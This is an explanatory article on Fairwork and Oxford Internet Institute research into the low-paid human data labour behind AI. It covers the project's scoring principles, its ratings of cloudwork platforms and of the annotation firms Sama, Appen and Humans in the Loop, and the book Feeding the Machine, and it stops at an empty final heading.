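# Fairwork and Oxford Internet Institute research on the hidden labour behind AI

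## From rating gig platforms to standards for AI work, 2018 to 2023

Data work is the human labour that prepares, labels, checks or filters the data and outputs of AI systems. Most of these systems learn from examples that people have to label, for instance by marking a shape in a photograph as a cyclist or a sentence as a threat. Large technology companies mostly buy the labour from outsourcing firms and online platforms, and many of the workers live in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), a University of Oxford department that studies the internet and society, have followed outsourced digital work since 2010. Through a project called Fairwork, they also publish scores for the companies.

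### The work and who organises it

Data annotation, the largest part of the trade, means adding labels to images, text, sound or video so that a model can learn from them. For *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024) observed this work in the Nairobi and Gulu offices of Sama, an annotation company, in April and May 2023. In a picture of a street, an annotator draws a rectangle around every car and pedestrian, or traces each one with a polygon if the client wants more precision. Every project at Sama had a target of at least 95% accuracy, and some makers of self-driving systems wanted 98% or 99%. Quality analysts, often former annotators, checked the results, and clients could send a batch back to be redone.

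Content moderators review posts or model outputs to find and remove harmful or forbidden material. On UHRS, an internal Microsoft platform, for example, workers read short pieces of text and mark the ones with adult content. Muldoon and colleagues count moderation as AI data work only when it feeds into an AI system, which leaves out many social media moderators. Workers often cannot tell whether their work does. A Brazilian worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, told Fairwork's researchers about sometimes recording gestures for a webcam without knowing whether the clips will be used to train AI.

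The OII typology sorts the organisations that arrange this work by whether the workers are employees or self-employed and by how each organisation relates to the company building the AI.

| | Self-employed workers, online | Employees, on the premises |
|---|---|---|
| Outside supplier, many kinds of work | Generalist platform (Amazon Mechanical Turk, Microworkers) | Generalist outsourcing firm |
| Outside supplier, specialised in AI data | AI data platform (Appen) | AI data outsourcing firm (Sama, CloudFactory) |
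| Inside the AI company | Internal platform (Microsoft's UHRS) | In-house annotation staff |

Most of the labour questions depend on the difference between the two columns. A cloudwork platform is a website that offers paid online tasks to people anywhere. The client posts an open call, and any registered worker may take the task. Pay is per task, sometimes a few cents. On a generalist platform, the client judges the result and can refuse to pay for it, and the worker usually has no supervisor to ask when a picture is ambiguous.

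An outsourcing firm (often called a BPO, for business process outsourcing) employs its workers, usually in large offices. Managers pass the client's instructions down to workers, and cases the instructions don't cover go back up. Clients pay more for this arrangement and get closer supervision, confidentiality agreements and a supplier with experience of their earlier batches. Workers get an employment contract, though possibly a short one, and share a building with their coworkers. Muldoon and colleagues point out that sharing a workplace lets people strike and picket in a way that scattered platform workers can't.

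### Fairwork and its league tables

Fairwork began in 2018, when participants at a workshop at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, drew up five principles of fair platform work: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. The project is based at the OII and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center and gets much of its money from the German development ministry. Mark Graham, an OII geographer who had studied East African outsourcing since 2010, led its work on AI. Its early ratings covered ride-hailing, delivery and other jobs tied to a place. In 2020 Fairwork wrote a separate version of the principles for cloudwork.

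Each principle is worth two points, so a company can score from 0 to 10. A 10 would mean only that a platform had met what Fairwork regards as the bare minimum. Fairwork expects managers to change their rules if its researchers discuss with them what would raise their score and then publish it.

Howson, Johnston and colleagues (2021) presented the first cloudwork ratings in June 2021, in *New report! Work in the Planetary Labour Market*. They had surveyed 792 workers in 75 countries and scored 17 platforms, with scores ranging from zero to seven. Nine platforms let workers contest decisions such as a rejected job or a suspended account. Only five could show that their terms were clear and did not make workers sign away legal rights, such as the right to join a class action. Two, Workana and Appen, had policies to keep the vast majority of their workers at or above the local minimum wage.

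Results were no better two years later. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *New Oxford Report Sheds Light on Labour Malpractices in the Remote Work* (2023), none of the 15 platforms in the new table met minimum standards, and the best score was 5. Fairwork (2023) surveyed 752 workers in 94 countries and looked separately at the 250 who worked for five platforms that supply AI companies: Appen, Clickworker, Microworkers, Amazon Mechanical Turk and Remotasks, the labour platform of the data company Scale AI. On average, these 250 workers spent 23 and a half hours a week on the platforms and earned $50.30, or about $2.15 an hour. More than six of those hours, about a quarter, were unpaid and went mostly on looking for tasks and taking qualifying tests. The pay figure is an average across 51 countries with very different prices, so it doesn't show whether a given worker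 earned enough to live on, and it is weaker evidence of poor conditions than the unpaid hours.

The top scores look much better in the 2025 table. Fairwork (2025) scored 16 platforms, drawing on a survey of 776 workers in 100 countries. It counted 56 changes at eight platforms since the 2023 edition, compared with 17 in the previous round.

| Platform | Main business | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
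| Appen | AI data, small tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Remotasks | AI data, small tasks | 1 | 2 |
| Clickworker | AI data, small tasks | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | AI data, small tasks | 0 | 0 |
| Microworkers | AI data, small tasks | 0 | 0 |
| ComeUp | Freelance services | 5 | 8 |
| Elharefa | Freelance services | 1 | 8 |
| Translated | Translation | not in table | 8 |
| Terawork | Freelance services | 5 | 7 |
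| Creative Words | Translation | not in table | 7 |
| Prolific | Research studies | 5 | 5 |
| SoyFreelancer | Freelance services | 2 | 4 |
| Fiverr | Freelance services | 1 | 2 |
| PeoplePerHour | Freelance services | 1 | 1 |
| Upwork | Freelance services | 2 | 1 |
| Freelancer | Freelance services | 0 | 0 |

Almost none of the improvement came from the platforms where AI data work is concentrated. The five platforms at the top of the table scored a combined 5 out of 50 points in 2023 and 6 in 2025. The nine others that appear in both editions went from 22 to 36. The comparison is rough because Fairwork revised its criteria in 2024 and because Prolific, Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer now sell AI data services too, but the pattern is strong enough to hold despite this. The scores that changed most were those of mid-sized or regional platforms, and half of the net gain came from a single Egyptian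 company, Elharefa.

Elharefa is also the clearest example of how a higher score can reflect new written policies without proving that workers are better off. Its score rose from 1 to 8 after it made 14 changes, nearly all of them new clauses in its terms of service, including a minimum wage policy, an appeal process, 30 days' notice of contract changes and a statement on freedom of association. Yet Mahmoud, an Egyptian student whom Fairwork interviewed for the same edition, named Elharefa among the platforms without effective ways to resolve disputes, though he may have been describing the time before the new rules. Fairwork cautions that the clauses' effect on workers still has to be checked in practice. Its survey supports that caution, since 31% of respondents across all the platforms had gone unpaid for some work and 40% did not know that an appeal process existed.

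Remotasks made 11 changes, including paying workers for time spent loading and reading tasks, but gained only one point, because a company must meet every condition for a point to receive it. Appen made two changes and its score stayed at 3. An Appen worker in Peru, identified as Alejandra, said she aimed to earn $10 to $15 over a day of six to nine hours and sometimes made $1 to $3. In September 2024 she woke to find her account deactivated, and four months later she still had no explanation. Fairwork estimates that the 56 changes will affect around two million people, but this figure counts everyone registered on the eight platforms, so it is an upper limit on how many people the changes could reach.

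### Ten principles for AI at work

Governments had already agreed on general principles for AI by the time of the first cloudwork table. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that sets economic policy standards, adopted five in 2019: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability. None of them specifies what an employer should do day to day. In October 2021 the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative, launched a project called "AI for Fair Work" and paid a team at the OII to turn the principles into workplace standards.

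For the *AI for Fair Work Report* (2022), Cant, Graham and colleagues reviewed 311 publications, drafted a set of principles, and discussed them in 21 interviews and a four-person focus group. They gave trade unions and other worker representatives the largest share of the interviews, eight, because they thought earlier AI ethics had mostly recorded the views of managers and owners. By Fairwork's own account, the people and organisations consulted over the year included Uber, Microsoft, the ILO and the Distributed AI Research Institute. A survey then tested the revised text. The 2022 report gives 117 as the number of responses, while a later project report gives it as the number of stakeholders who were sent the survey. The earlier account is more detailed and probably correct.

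This work produced ten principles in November 2022. Under the first, no use of AI is fair in a workplace that fails on ordinary matters such as wages, safety and the right to organise. The second extends an employer's responsibility along the AI supply chain, which includes the clients, contractors, platforms and workers behind a system. Cant and colleagues give the example of a fast-food restaurant that uses software to take orders by voice. The software depends on recordings of people saying the names of the dishes, which someone, probably on a cloudwork platform, had to label. If that person's working conditions are bad, the restaurant's use of AI isn't fair, even if it treats its cooks well.

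The other eight ask employers to explain AI systems to the people who work under them, eliminate discrimination, let workers challenge automated decisions, limit data collection, protect safety, use AI to improve jobs rather than make them less skilled, test systems before deployment, and bargain collectively over all of these matters. Cant and colleagues argued that employers should not deploy a system that can't meet these principles, whatever its benefits, and that some kinds of invasive surveillance should be illegal. They also insisted that voluntary principles cannot replace legislation.

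The GPAI report may carry less official weight than the names on its cover suggest. Its disclaimer states that it reflects the personal opinions of the experts involved, and not necessarily those of their organisations, GPAI or GPAI's member governments. The disclaimer also states that GPAI is separate from the OECD and that the report does not represent the OECD's views.

### Amazon, Sama and the move to five

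In 2023 GPAI partnered with Fairwork to make the principles usable for scoring. The researchers applied them at Sama in Kenya and Uganda, as an example of the people who make AI, and at Amazon's British warehouses, as an example of the people who work under it.

For *Fairwork Amazon Report 2024*, Ustek Spilda, Brittain and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 warehouse workers, visited two sites in Manchester, spoke to managers and stood on picket lines. They gave Amazon no score and called the study exploratory. Their main finding was that the work had become more intense. Robots now bring the shelves to workers, which saves them miles of walking a day, but one worker who had moved from a manual site to a robotic one said the expected pace had risen from about 70 items an hour to at least 180. Workers knew that software tracked their rate and idle minutes and that falling behind could lead to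 discipline, but they did not know how Amazon calculated the target. Almost all described persistent aches and exhaustion.

Amazon's starting pay in April 2024 was at least 30p an hour above the voluntary "real living wage" outside London but could fall 15p short of it in London. Ustek Spilda and colleagues judged that the company's staff forums were not independent of management. Amazon disputed the overall account, denying that it set rates by "some faceless algorithms" and saying that it had half as many injuries as other British retail and logistics businesses. The researchers could not use 22 interviews to test that figure or to establish how common each complaint was among Amazon's 75,000 British employees.

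The warehouse also relies on data work. Cameras film workers putting goods on shelves, and when the software can't confirm that an item went in the right place, the clip goes to a human reviewer. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism traced some of those reviewers to India and Costa Rica.

The revised standards, dated 27 July 2023, have five principles instead of ten. The OECD's *AI for Fair Work* (2025) attributes the change to research participants, who kept raising the same basic matters: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues (2023), in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023*, add the practical reason that the new version had to work as a scoring framework. Both explanations seem true, but Fairwork had used the same five headings since 2018, so workers' priorities happened to match the project's existing template. The Amazon study can only partly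 have shaped the revised standards, since most of its fieldwork ran from April 2023 to April 2024.

The change made the standards far easier to check. One 2022 benchmark was that organisations "commit to supporting" the ILO's decent work agenda. The 2023 text sets a minimum of one hour of breaks in every eight hours worked, if national law has no rule. The change also narrowed the standards' scope. A single point now covers explanation, data and automated decisions, responsibility for suppliers is reduced to a clause about monitoring subcontractors, and the requirement to test systems before deployment has no direct equivalent.

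| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Fair pay | At least the local minimum wage for all hours worked, on time and in full | At least a living wage for all hours worked |
| Fair conditions | Protection from risks such as strain and traumatic content; limits on hours; breaks | Paid leave, and help with health costs where no public system covers them |
| Fair contracts | A clear contract under local law; on long projects, the option of one that lasts as long as the project | The option of a permanent contract after three years; severance pay; monitoring of subcontractors |
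| Fair management | Policies against harassment and discrimination; a right to appeal against discipline | Explanations of AI decisions and appeals against them; no excessive surveillance or data collection |
| Fair representation | Freedom to organise, and a published willingness to bargain with an independent body | A real role for workers in governing the company, or formal recognition of a union or similar body and steps towards a collective agreement |

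These thresholds differ from the cloudwork ones, so an 8 for ComeUp and an 8 for an outsourcing firm would not describe equally good jobs. On a cloudwork platform, the second pay point requires only the local minimum wage, which is where the pay thresholds in Fairwork's AI principles start (Fairwork, 2023). Fairwork Certification, a non-profit later spun out of the research project, keeps the same five headings in its current standard, with some thresholds reworded.

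### How a company gets its score

To score a company, researchers first collect public information about it, including contracts, terms of service, policies and disputes. They then ask managers for an interview and for evidence on each threshold. If the managers refuse, the researchers score the company on the other evidence.

The researchers next gather evidence from workers. They interviewed workers at Sama and Amazon, while the cloudwork team uses a paid online survey. In the 2025 round, the survey had up to 70 respondents for each global platform and at least 30 for each regional one. Respondents must have been on the platform for at least a month. Recruiting them without the company's involvement is a recurring difficulty. In 2025 the team found workers for 11 platforms by posting the survey as a job on the platform itself, and for three through social media groups or workers' forums.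 On one platform, managers sent out some of the invitations, and the researchers surveyed more people than they needed so that the company couldn't know whose answers counted.

The core team compares the three kinds of evidence and agrees on a score. In the cloudwork ratings, three colleagues from Fairwork at Oxford and two from its country teams, none of whom worked on the rating, then review it. Because the reviewers also belong to Fairwork, this is more a check on consistency than an external audit. Companies see where they fall short and can respond with comments, new evidence or changes before the final score. Sama received its first findings in August 2023 and made changes that Cant and colleagues took into account in the score of 5 out of 10 they published that December. A published score therefore describes a company after it has had the chance to respond, and can be much better than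 the first findings.

A company can earn the second point of a principle only if it has earned the first, so a firm that pays more than a living wage can still score zero for pay. Suppose a hypothetical firm operates in a country where the minimum wage is $1.00 an hour and a living wage is $1.50. It pays $1.80 an hour for a 40-hour week, but its annotators regularly work four more hours without pay to meet their targets. They still average about $1.64 an hour over the 44 hours, which is above the living wage. The firm nevertheless fails the first threshold, because Fairwork requires employers to pay workers in full and compensate every hour accurately. It therefore scores zero out of two for pay, the same as a firm that pays 50 cents an hour. Appen was in a similar position in 2025. It had evidence of a minimum wage policy, which counts towards the second pay point for platforms, but had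 not earned the first, which concerns payment for all completed work.

Fairwork awards points only on clear evidence, and states that a missing point means it could not find proof that the company complies. Amazon Mechanical Turk's score of 0 could therefore reflect terrible practices, or include some decent ones that nobody documented. The rule puts the burden of proof on the company, which is reasonable when the company holds most of the records, but it also rewards firms that write good policies and answer emails. The surveys also don't aim to be representative. Seventy volunteers can show that non-payment happens on a platform and contradict a manager who denies it, but they can't show how often it happens across a workforce of hundreds of thousands.

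## What Fairwork found inside data-work companies, 2023 to 2025

Fairwork has scored three outsourcing firms under its AI principles: Sama in Kenya and Uganda, Appen's office in the Philippines, and Humans in the Loop, a Bulgarian company that gives annotation work to refugees and people in conflict zones. The sample is small, as *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) identified 116 outsourcing firms that do annotation or moderation. It is also probably favourable, because all three firms agreed to take part, and Sama and Humans in the Loop sell themselves to clients as ethical suppliers.

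| Principle (two points each) | Sama 2023 | Sama 2025 | Appen 2025 | Humans in the Loop 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

### Sama in 2023

Sama's business model was impact sourcing, which means deliberately hiring poor or excluded people and presenting this as a social benefit. Its ethical reputation had helped it win investors and clients. In early 2023 it asked Fairwork to assess its offices in East Africa, where it employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people. Sama did not pay for the study and had no veto over the findings, although its lead collaborator, Alex Shee, was also an expert for GPAI, the study's sponsor.

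Cant and colleagues visited three of the offices. During one visit, a worker told them that managers weren't shouting as they usually did, because the researchers were there. They also conducted 46 interviews. Sama put them in touch with some of its employees, and they found other current and former workers through personal contacts, without the company's knowledge.

Unpaid overtime was a major problem. Workers stayed late or came in at weekends to reach their targets, and one reported working 60 hours a week or more, above Kenya's legal limit of 58. An annotator in Gulu, whom the researchers call Abbo, had worked seven days a week for more than a year. Her daily target had risen from 500 tasks to 800, she had blackouts from exhaustion, and she had received no overtime pay for three months. Sama had publicly promised a living wage, but it treated its own estimate of that wage as a guideline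 and could pay substantially less.

Many workers had contracts of one or three months, and some had gone from one short contract to the next for years. When a contract ended, Sama might put the worker "on the bench", which meant waiting without pay, possibly for months, for a new contract that might not come. Managers could get rid of workers simply by letting their contracts run out. Some women lost their jobs shortly before they were due to give birth, which made them ineligible for paid maternity leave. Sama's senior managers said they had not known how common one-month contracts were.

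One interviewee described a "culture of fear" in which workers who complained about pay or conditions could lose their jobs. A team leader called people who questioned targets "poison". Workers also reported bullying, favouritism and sexual harassment.

Sama earned no points on these findings. After seeing them in August, it made or promised 24 changes, and by December it scored 5. It raised base salaries by up to 15% to match its living wage estimate, set up a system to monitor overtime, and promised to make 12 months the default length of a contract. It also let workers report a pregnancy without telling their line manager. Cant and colleagues gave no points for management, because new policies would take time to change the culture. They were less cautious about pay, awarding both points for changes at most a few months old.

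### The follow-up in 2025

Fairwork then went back to see whether Sama had kept its promises. Sama agreed to take part but refused to allow access to its offices or a company-wide survey. Fairwork (2025) instead reached 32 current and recent workers through unions, worker organisations, academic contacts and a public call on social media. People who answer such a call may be unhappier than their coworkers, and a survey of all staff would have helped check what they said.

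The researchers could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of its 24 commitments. It had not made one-year contracts the default, for instance, and a worker called Faith had hers renewed every six months. Sama now matched contracts to the length of the project, which was better than a series of one-month contracts. But it offered nobody a permanent job, paid no severance when a contract ran out, and still benched people. It had stopped using screen-monitoring software, though one worker said managers controlled even visits to the toilet.

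Workers still described bullying and favouritism, and many feared retaliation. Sama had adopted a policy that recognised their right to join a union and bargain collectively. One worker said that people who asked for higher pay or shorter hours were told, "You have a choice; you can quit."

During the assessment, Sama made or promised another 22 changes. Its final score was 3, two points lower than in 2023. It lost the living-wage point because its calculation left dependents out of food costs. It lost the point for paid leave and a safety net because workers on casual contracts did not get the leave and health insurance that fixed-term staff received.

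Neither loss is good evidence that the jobs had become worse. Fairwork does not report that Sama had worsened its formula or taken benefits away from casual workers since 2023, and the company's minimum salaries had gone up. The researchers more likely looked closely in 2025 at things they had accepted in 2023. They had also tightened the rules, so that a promise counted only if it had led to concrete improvements. Sama's 2023 score depended so heavily on new commitments that it would have been much closer to the initial zero under that rule. By a constant standard, work at Sama probably improved somewhat between the two studies, even though the published score fell.

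However, Fairwork did not apply the new rule evenly. The first pay point requires a company to pay for every hour worked. Sama had promised in 2023 to eliminate unpaid overtime, but in 2025 workers said that time spent correcting tasks and attending meetings and wellness sessions could still go unpaid. Sama rewrote its overtime policy to count these activities as working time and told its staff, and Fairwork awarded the point.

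Fairwork's rule also allows points for existing policies, so the decision may comply with it. But Sama had already rewritten its overtime policy in 2023, and the unpaid work had continued. For the management principle, Fairwork wanted proof that new measures had changed what happened at work, and it gave Sama no points. If Fairwork had applied the same test to pay, Sama would have had 2 points at most.

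### How to calculate a living wage

Sama said it used the Anker method, a common way to estimate living wages. The method adds up what a family needs for a basic but decent life and divides the total by the number of earners. Suppose a family of four has two earners and spends $40 a month on food for each person. Each earner then has to cover $80 of food a month. If a company counts only the worker's own food, its living wage will be $40 a month too low, even if everything else is right.

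In August 2025, Sama raised its minimum salaries by 2% to 5%, to 30,805 shillings a month in Kenya (about $238) and slightly more in dollar terms in Uganda. Fairwork judged that these salaries were still below independent estimates that include dependents, but did not say by how much. Some of the workers it interviewed relied on loans to get by.

Fairwork (2025) found that data workers at Appen's office in Imus, near Manila, earned a basic rate of about 644 pesos a day, or 743 pesos ($12.73) with allowances. The legal minimum was 560 pesos. The IBON Foundation, a Philippine research organisation, put the living wage at 1,146 pesos, so Appen's pay was 35% below it even with allowances.

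Appen's managers argued that IBON's figure covers the needs of a whole family and that Fairwork should compare it with the family's combined income. IBON advised Fairwork to keep comparing it with each worker's pay, because nobody could estimate how many earners each family had. The point depends on this choice, because if two full-time earners shared the cost, each would need 573 pesos a day, which is less than Appen's basic rate.

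Appen's argument has some merit. IBON publishes the figure as a "family living wage", while the Anker method, which Fairwork uses where no local figure exists, divides by the number of earners. Fairwork therefore held Appen to a stricter standard than Sama. Still, the pay is clearly too low for someone supporting a family alone. In Fairwork's survey of the office, 36% of respondents said they worried about covering their living costs "most of the time" and 21% said "always". Only 5% said they never worried.

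### Tool time and moderation at Appen

Appen's Imus office had about 1,400 data workers when the assessment began in September 2024. Appen was more open than Sama had been in 2025. It hosted a visit and emailed the researchers' survey invitation to all its workers, and 129 completed the survey. The researchers also interviewed 14 workers.

Some projects require eight hours a day of "tool time", the time a worker spends actively submitting tasks. After two minutes without activity, the software starts counting idle time. Workers on these projects said they felt unable to take their full paid breaks. Marites, who tags items in thousands of images a day, said annotators ask each other to click their mouse while they go to the toilet.

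Appen also has a form of benching, called "mandatory time off". When a project ends or a client sends less work, Appen tells workers to stay at home without pay until there is more work. Managers said this usually lasted no more than a week and gave workers flexibility, but Marites had sometimes waited for months. Nearly half of those surveyed had worked at Appen for three years or more, yet the company offered them no permanent contracts. Workers had no paid leave in their first year, including sick leave. Appen's managers described permanent contracts and paid leave for everyone as near-term goals.

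Some workers moderate explicit material. One moderator wrote that the harm "appears in dreams", in conversation and during chores, and that "there should be a cleanse every week for us to be sane". Another said that moderators keep picturing the content when they are off duty, but get used to it. During the assessment, Appen gave moderators ten extra days of paid leave a year, more counselling and a tool that blurs images. Moderators still have to unblur images they can't judge otherwise. Counselling ends two weeks after a moderator leaves, while UNI Global, an international union federation, recommends at least 24 months of support. Fairwork gave Appen no points for conditions.

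In an April 2025 reply about content moderators' working conditions, Appen (2025) wrote that it "does not engage in this type of content moderation work". That same month, it was introducing psychological assessments for moderators at Imus. Appen may have meant a narrower kind of moderation in its reply.

Appen's full marks for management are hard to reconcile with what some workers told Fairwork. To earn the first management point, a company must not disadvantage anyone for raising concerns. Carlos, a long-serving annotator, said he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining, and that a colleague had received a warning for resting his eyes. Fairwork based the point on Appen's policies against harassment and abuse of authority, a clearer right to appeal against dismissal, and interviews in which several workers called their managers supportive. It doesn't say how many workers described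 retaliation, so readers can't weigh those accounts against the evidence in Appen's favour. Fairwork counted similar accounts against Sama, which had promised new safeguards but not yet put them into practice.

The second management point requires a company to avoid excessive surveillance. In March 2025, Appen stopped using Time Doctor, a monitoring program that Sama had also used. It also deleted a clause that allowed it to collect data on union membership. But Fairwork does not report that Appen abandoned tool time, the form of monitoring that made workers afraid to leave their desks.

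### Humans in the Loop

Humans in the Loop hires freelance annotators directly in Bulgaria and passes other projects to charities and small companies, which find and pay the workers. By the end of the study, it had partners in Syria, Afghanistan, Kenya and Lebanon. About 125 people worked on its projects in an average quarter, most of them in Syria. Alyanak and colleagues received 19 survey responses and interviewed six workers, but could not recruit people from every partner.

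Some workers did not receive their full pay. The company's minimum rate was €4 an hour, but one worker reported losing about 25% to transaction fees and other deductions. The company's first audit found that workers in some places could be losing up to 40%, which would reduce €4 to €2.40. In March 2025, the company raised the minimum to €5, an increase it had been planning before the study, and capped partners' deductions for bank, conversion and related fees at 10%. A worker on the minimum rate should now receive at least €4.50 an hour after those fees. Each quarter, the company also asks at least a tenth of its workers how much they received.

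These were among 14 changes that Humans in the Loop made or agreed to. The company also began checking that partners gave workers written terms for each project, and it gave subcontracted workers a way to complain directly to the company, which some had lacked. The company itself chose the members of its board of worker representatives, and some workers had never heard of the board. It promised to hold board elections in early 2026.

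Its score of 6 was the highest of the three, although its freelancers had neither secure jobs nor paid leave. Fairwork applies the living wage to hours worked, so a worker can earn a living wage for ten hours of annotation and then nothing for the rest of the month. Evidence for the new pay rules was also limited because the research ended only two months after the March changes. The audits are still a better safeguard than Sama's rewritten overtime policy because the company asks workers what they received, even if it runs the audits itself.

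### Lawsuits, layoffs and liquidation

Fairwork's scores for Sama don't cover its most controversial work, which was moderating content for Meta in Nairobi until March 2023. Former moderators have sued both companies over psychological and other harm they say the work caused. More than 100 former workers are seeking accountability for conditions they describe as exploitative, according to Nabiswa in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour*.

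The dispute was continuing in November 2026. Ngugi (2026) explains in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the legal fight is testing whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the moderators' welfare because it never formally employed them. The Oversight Lab, a human rights group that works on Africa's technology sector, was calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms. But Kenya's parliament had been considering a draft business law that Fairwork warned in 2025 could limit those firms' liability for labour abuses, and 35 workers had gone to court to challenge it.

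Sama continued to do other work for Meta after giving up moderation. In April 2026, Meta ended a major contract, and Sama announced it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That was about a third of the more than 3,000 workers in Kenya that Fairwork had reported in its 2025 assessment. Sama said it had tried to keep the contract and was supporting the people affected. Annepeace Alwala, who led its Kenyan operations, said changes in client programmes were standard in the industry.

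Sama had kept one point for contracts, which Fairwork awarded largely because contracts now lasted as long as the projects. The layoffs showed that this gives workers little security when a client can end a project early. Vota (2026) makes a similar complaint about the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm, in the title of a commentary, *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*.

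Seven months later, Sama was winding down and liquidating its assets, according to a letter to creditors that Perrigo (2026) reported on in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. Sama blamed the lawsuits, though losing the Meta contract probably hurt it too. Whether Meta is liable now matters more to the former moderators, because Sama may have little money left to pay them if they win.

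## Feeding the Machine, 2024: the book's evidence, argument and critics

The 2023 visits to Sama also led to a book for general readers. In *Feeding the Machine*, Muldoon, Graham and Cant (2024) argue that AI depends on millions of badly treated workers whom technology companies keep out of sight. All three work at Fairwork, according to the *Callum Cant* author page from Canongate, the book's British publisher. Mark Graham directs the project, and James Muldoon and Callum Cant teach management at the University of Essex.

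Graham explained how the book began in *Behind the Screen*, an interview for Northwestern University in Qatar's NU-Q Views. The researchers had met workers in tears at a Kenyan company, evidently Sama, that sold its services as ethical AI, and they decided that an academic report would not be enough. They therefore started the book with a strong view of the industry, but they had also seen far more of it than most of its critics. They say the book draws on more than ten years of fieldwork, including hundreds of interviews.

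### Eight working lives

The introduction and the first seven chapters each open with one person's work, then turn to that person's part of the industry. Mercy moderates Facebook posts for an outsourcing firm in Kenya. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a business ethics project at the University of Texas, she watches 500 to 1,000 videos in an eight-to-ten-hour day, which leaves between half a minute and just over a minute for each. Some show suicides, torture or beheadings. One day she opened a video of a fatal car crash and realised that the victim was her grandfather.

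Anita labels pictures in Uganda so that driverless cars can learn what to avoid. She works long shifts with few breaks and high targets. Publishers Weekly's review of *Feeding the Machine* puts her pay at the equivalent of $1.16 an hour.

Some of the others have much better jobs. Li, a machine learning engineer in London, worries that her employer gives too little guidance on sensitive topics, such as whether a model should call a particular event a genocide. Annotators, who are often badly paid, end up deciding. Laura, a voice artist in Ireland, now competes for work with a cheap synthetic copy of her own voice. A company made the copy from her recordings, legally but without her consent. The remaining four are a data centre technician in Iceland, an Amazon warehouse worker in Coventry, a Silicon Valley investor and an African labour organiser.

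### The "extraction machine"

Muldoon told Jaffe in *The Hidden Human Labor Behind AI* that technology executives like to present AI as a kind of magic. He and his coauthors call it an "extraction machine". It takes in electricity, water and minerals, the labour of people like Anita, and other people's books, songs and pictures, which AI companies often don't pay for. The companies repackage all this and sell it. The largest keep most of the profit because they also have what Muldoon and his coauthors call "infrastructural power", ownership of the data centres, undersea cables and chips that everyone else needs.

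The book argues that these companies can push costs and risks down to workers because most data work is standardised and needs little equipment, so a client can move it quickly. Graham (2024) says in *The Hidden Human Cost of AI* that if regulation raises costs in Kenya, the jobs can go to India, and if India's costs rise, they can go to the Philippines. Outsourcing firms compete for contracts on price, which pushes them to pay little, set high targets and keep workers' contracts short. When a client needs fewer people, the outsourcing firm stops paying some of its workers and the client owes them nothing.

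Unemployment strengthens the employer's position. Sama's managers told the researchers in 2023 that at any time about 40,000 people had applied for jobs, 2,000 had finished the introductory training and 1,000 former project workers were waiting for another project. The company employed at most 4,000 people in East Africa, and workers who objected to unpaid overtime knew how many others were available.

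Secrecy also protects the client. Companies along the AI supply chain sign confidentiality agreements with one another, and an annotation firm may have to label ten million images without knowing what product they are for. The public then has little chance of finding out which brand to blame.

*Feeding the Machine* connects all of this to colonial history. Outsourcing firms find cheap English-speaking workers in former British and American colonies. According to Seaton's review, *James Muldoon, Mark Graham, and Callum Cant* (2026), the book also notes that fibre-optic cables follow the ocean routes of older telegraph cables and come ashore at ports that merchant ships once used. Muldoon told Jaffe that a single company could have its top managers near San Francisco, its marketing and IT staff elsewhere in America, and its annotators on temporary contracts in Kenya or the Philippines. In a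 more theoretical paper, Muldoon and Wu add that AI production spreads Western values and pushes other kinds of knowledge aside.

The point about language and wages is much stronger than the one about cables. Engineers may reuse a cable route because the seabed and harbour suit it, so the reuse is weak evidence of who benefits from the traffic. English and low wages help explain why American companies buy annotation in Nairobi, though they would explain it even without a continuing colonial relationship. The history helps explain why so many people there have no better offer.

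### Why ethical branding falls short

*The poverty of ethical AI* (Muldoon, Cant and colleagues, 2023), an academic paper about Sama, had already made the book's case against ethical branding. It examines whether impact sourcing can deliver what it promises in a market that rewards low prices, and concludes that competition pushes impact sourcing companies to limit their social benefits unless workers, campaigners or regulators resist.

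Sama's ethical reputation attracted investors and managers but helped less in winning contracts. One employee described clients' interest as "more hit and miss", because some chose Sama for its mission while others saw it as a sign of lower quality. A supplier in this position can't easily charge more to cover better wages.

In hiring, Sama's business needs also conflicted with its mission. Its rules favoured poor applicants with little education, but managers in Gulu preferred graduates because they learned the work faster, and almost everyone the researchers interviewed there had a degree. By Sama's count, it had made an impact on 65,343 people since 2008, but only 15,083 of them had worked for it, and most of the rest were those workers' dependents.

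The argument about investors is weaker. Sama began as a non-profit, became a for-profit company and raised $84.8 million in two funding rounds. Muldoon and colleagues reason that late-stage investors usually want to triple their money on a successful company in about six years, which would make it hard to pay generous wages. Yet they report in the same paper that, according to Sama's managers, two of its backers, a development fund and a pension fund, would accept lower margins and wait longer for a return. The pressure on Sama may therefore have come more from its clients than from its owners.

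After these criticisms, Muldoon and colleagues surprisingly end the paper by calling Sama's willingness to change "commendable". The timing partly explains this. They submitted the paper on 1 July 2023, before Sama saw their findings, and they describe its changes only in the conclusion. The praise is also compatible with their argument, because a public Fairwork score is one of the outside pressures that can work against the market. But they also predicted that the changes, which they had checked in follow-up conversations with some of the workers, would "substantially increase the fairness of work" at Sama. When Fairwork returned in 2025, workers still described unpaid tasks and benching, which suggests that this prediction was too confident and that the paper's main argument was closer to the truth.

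### Can eight people stand for millions?

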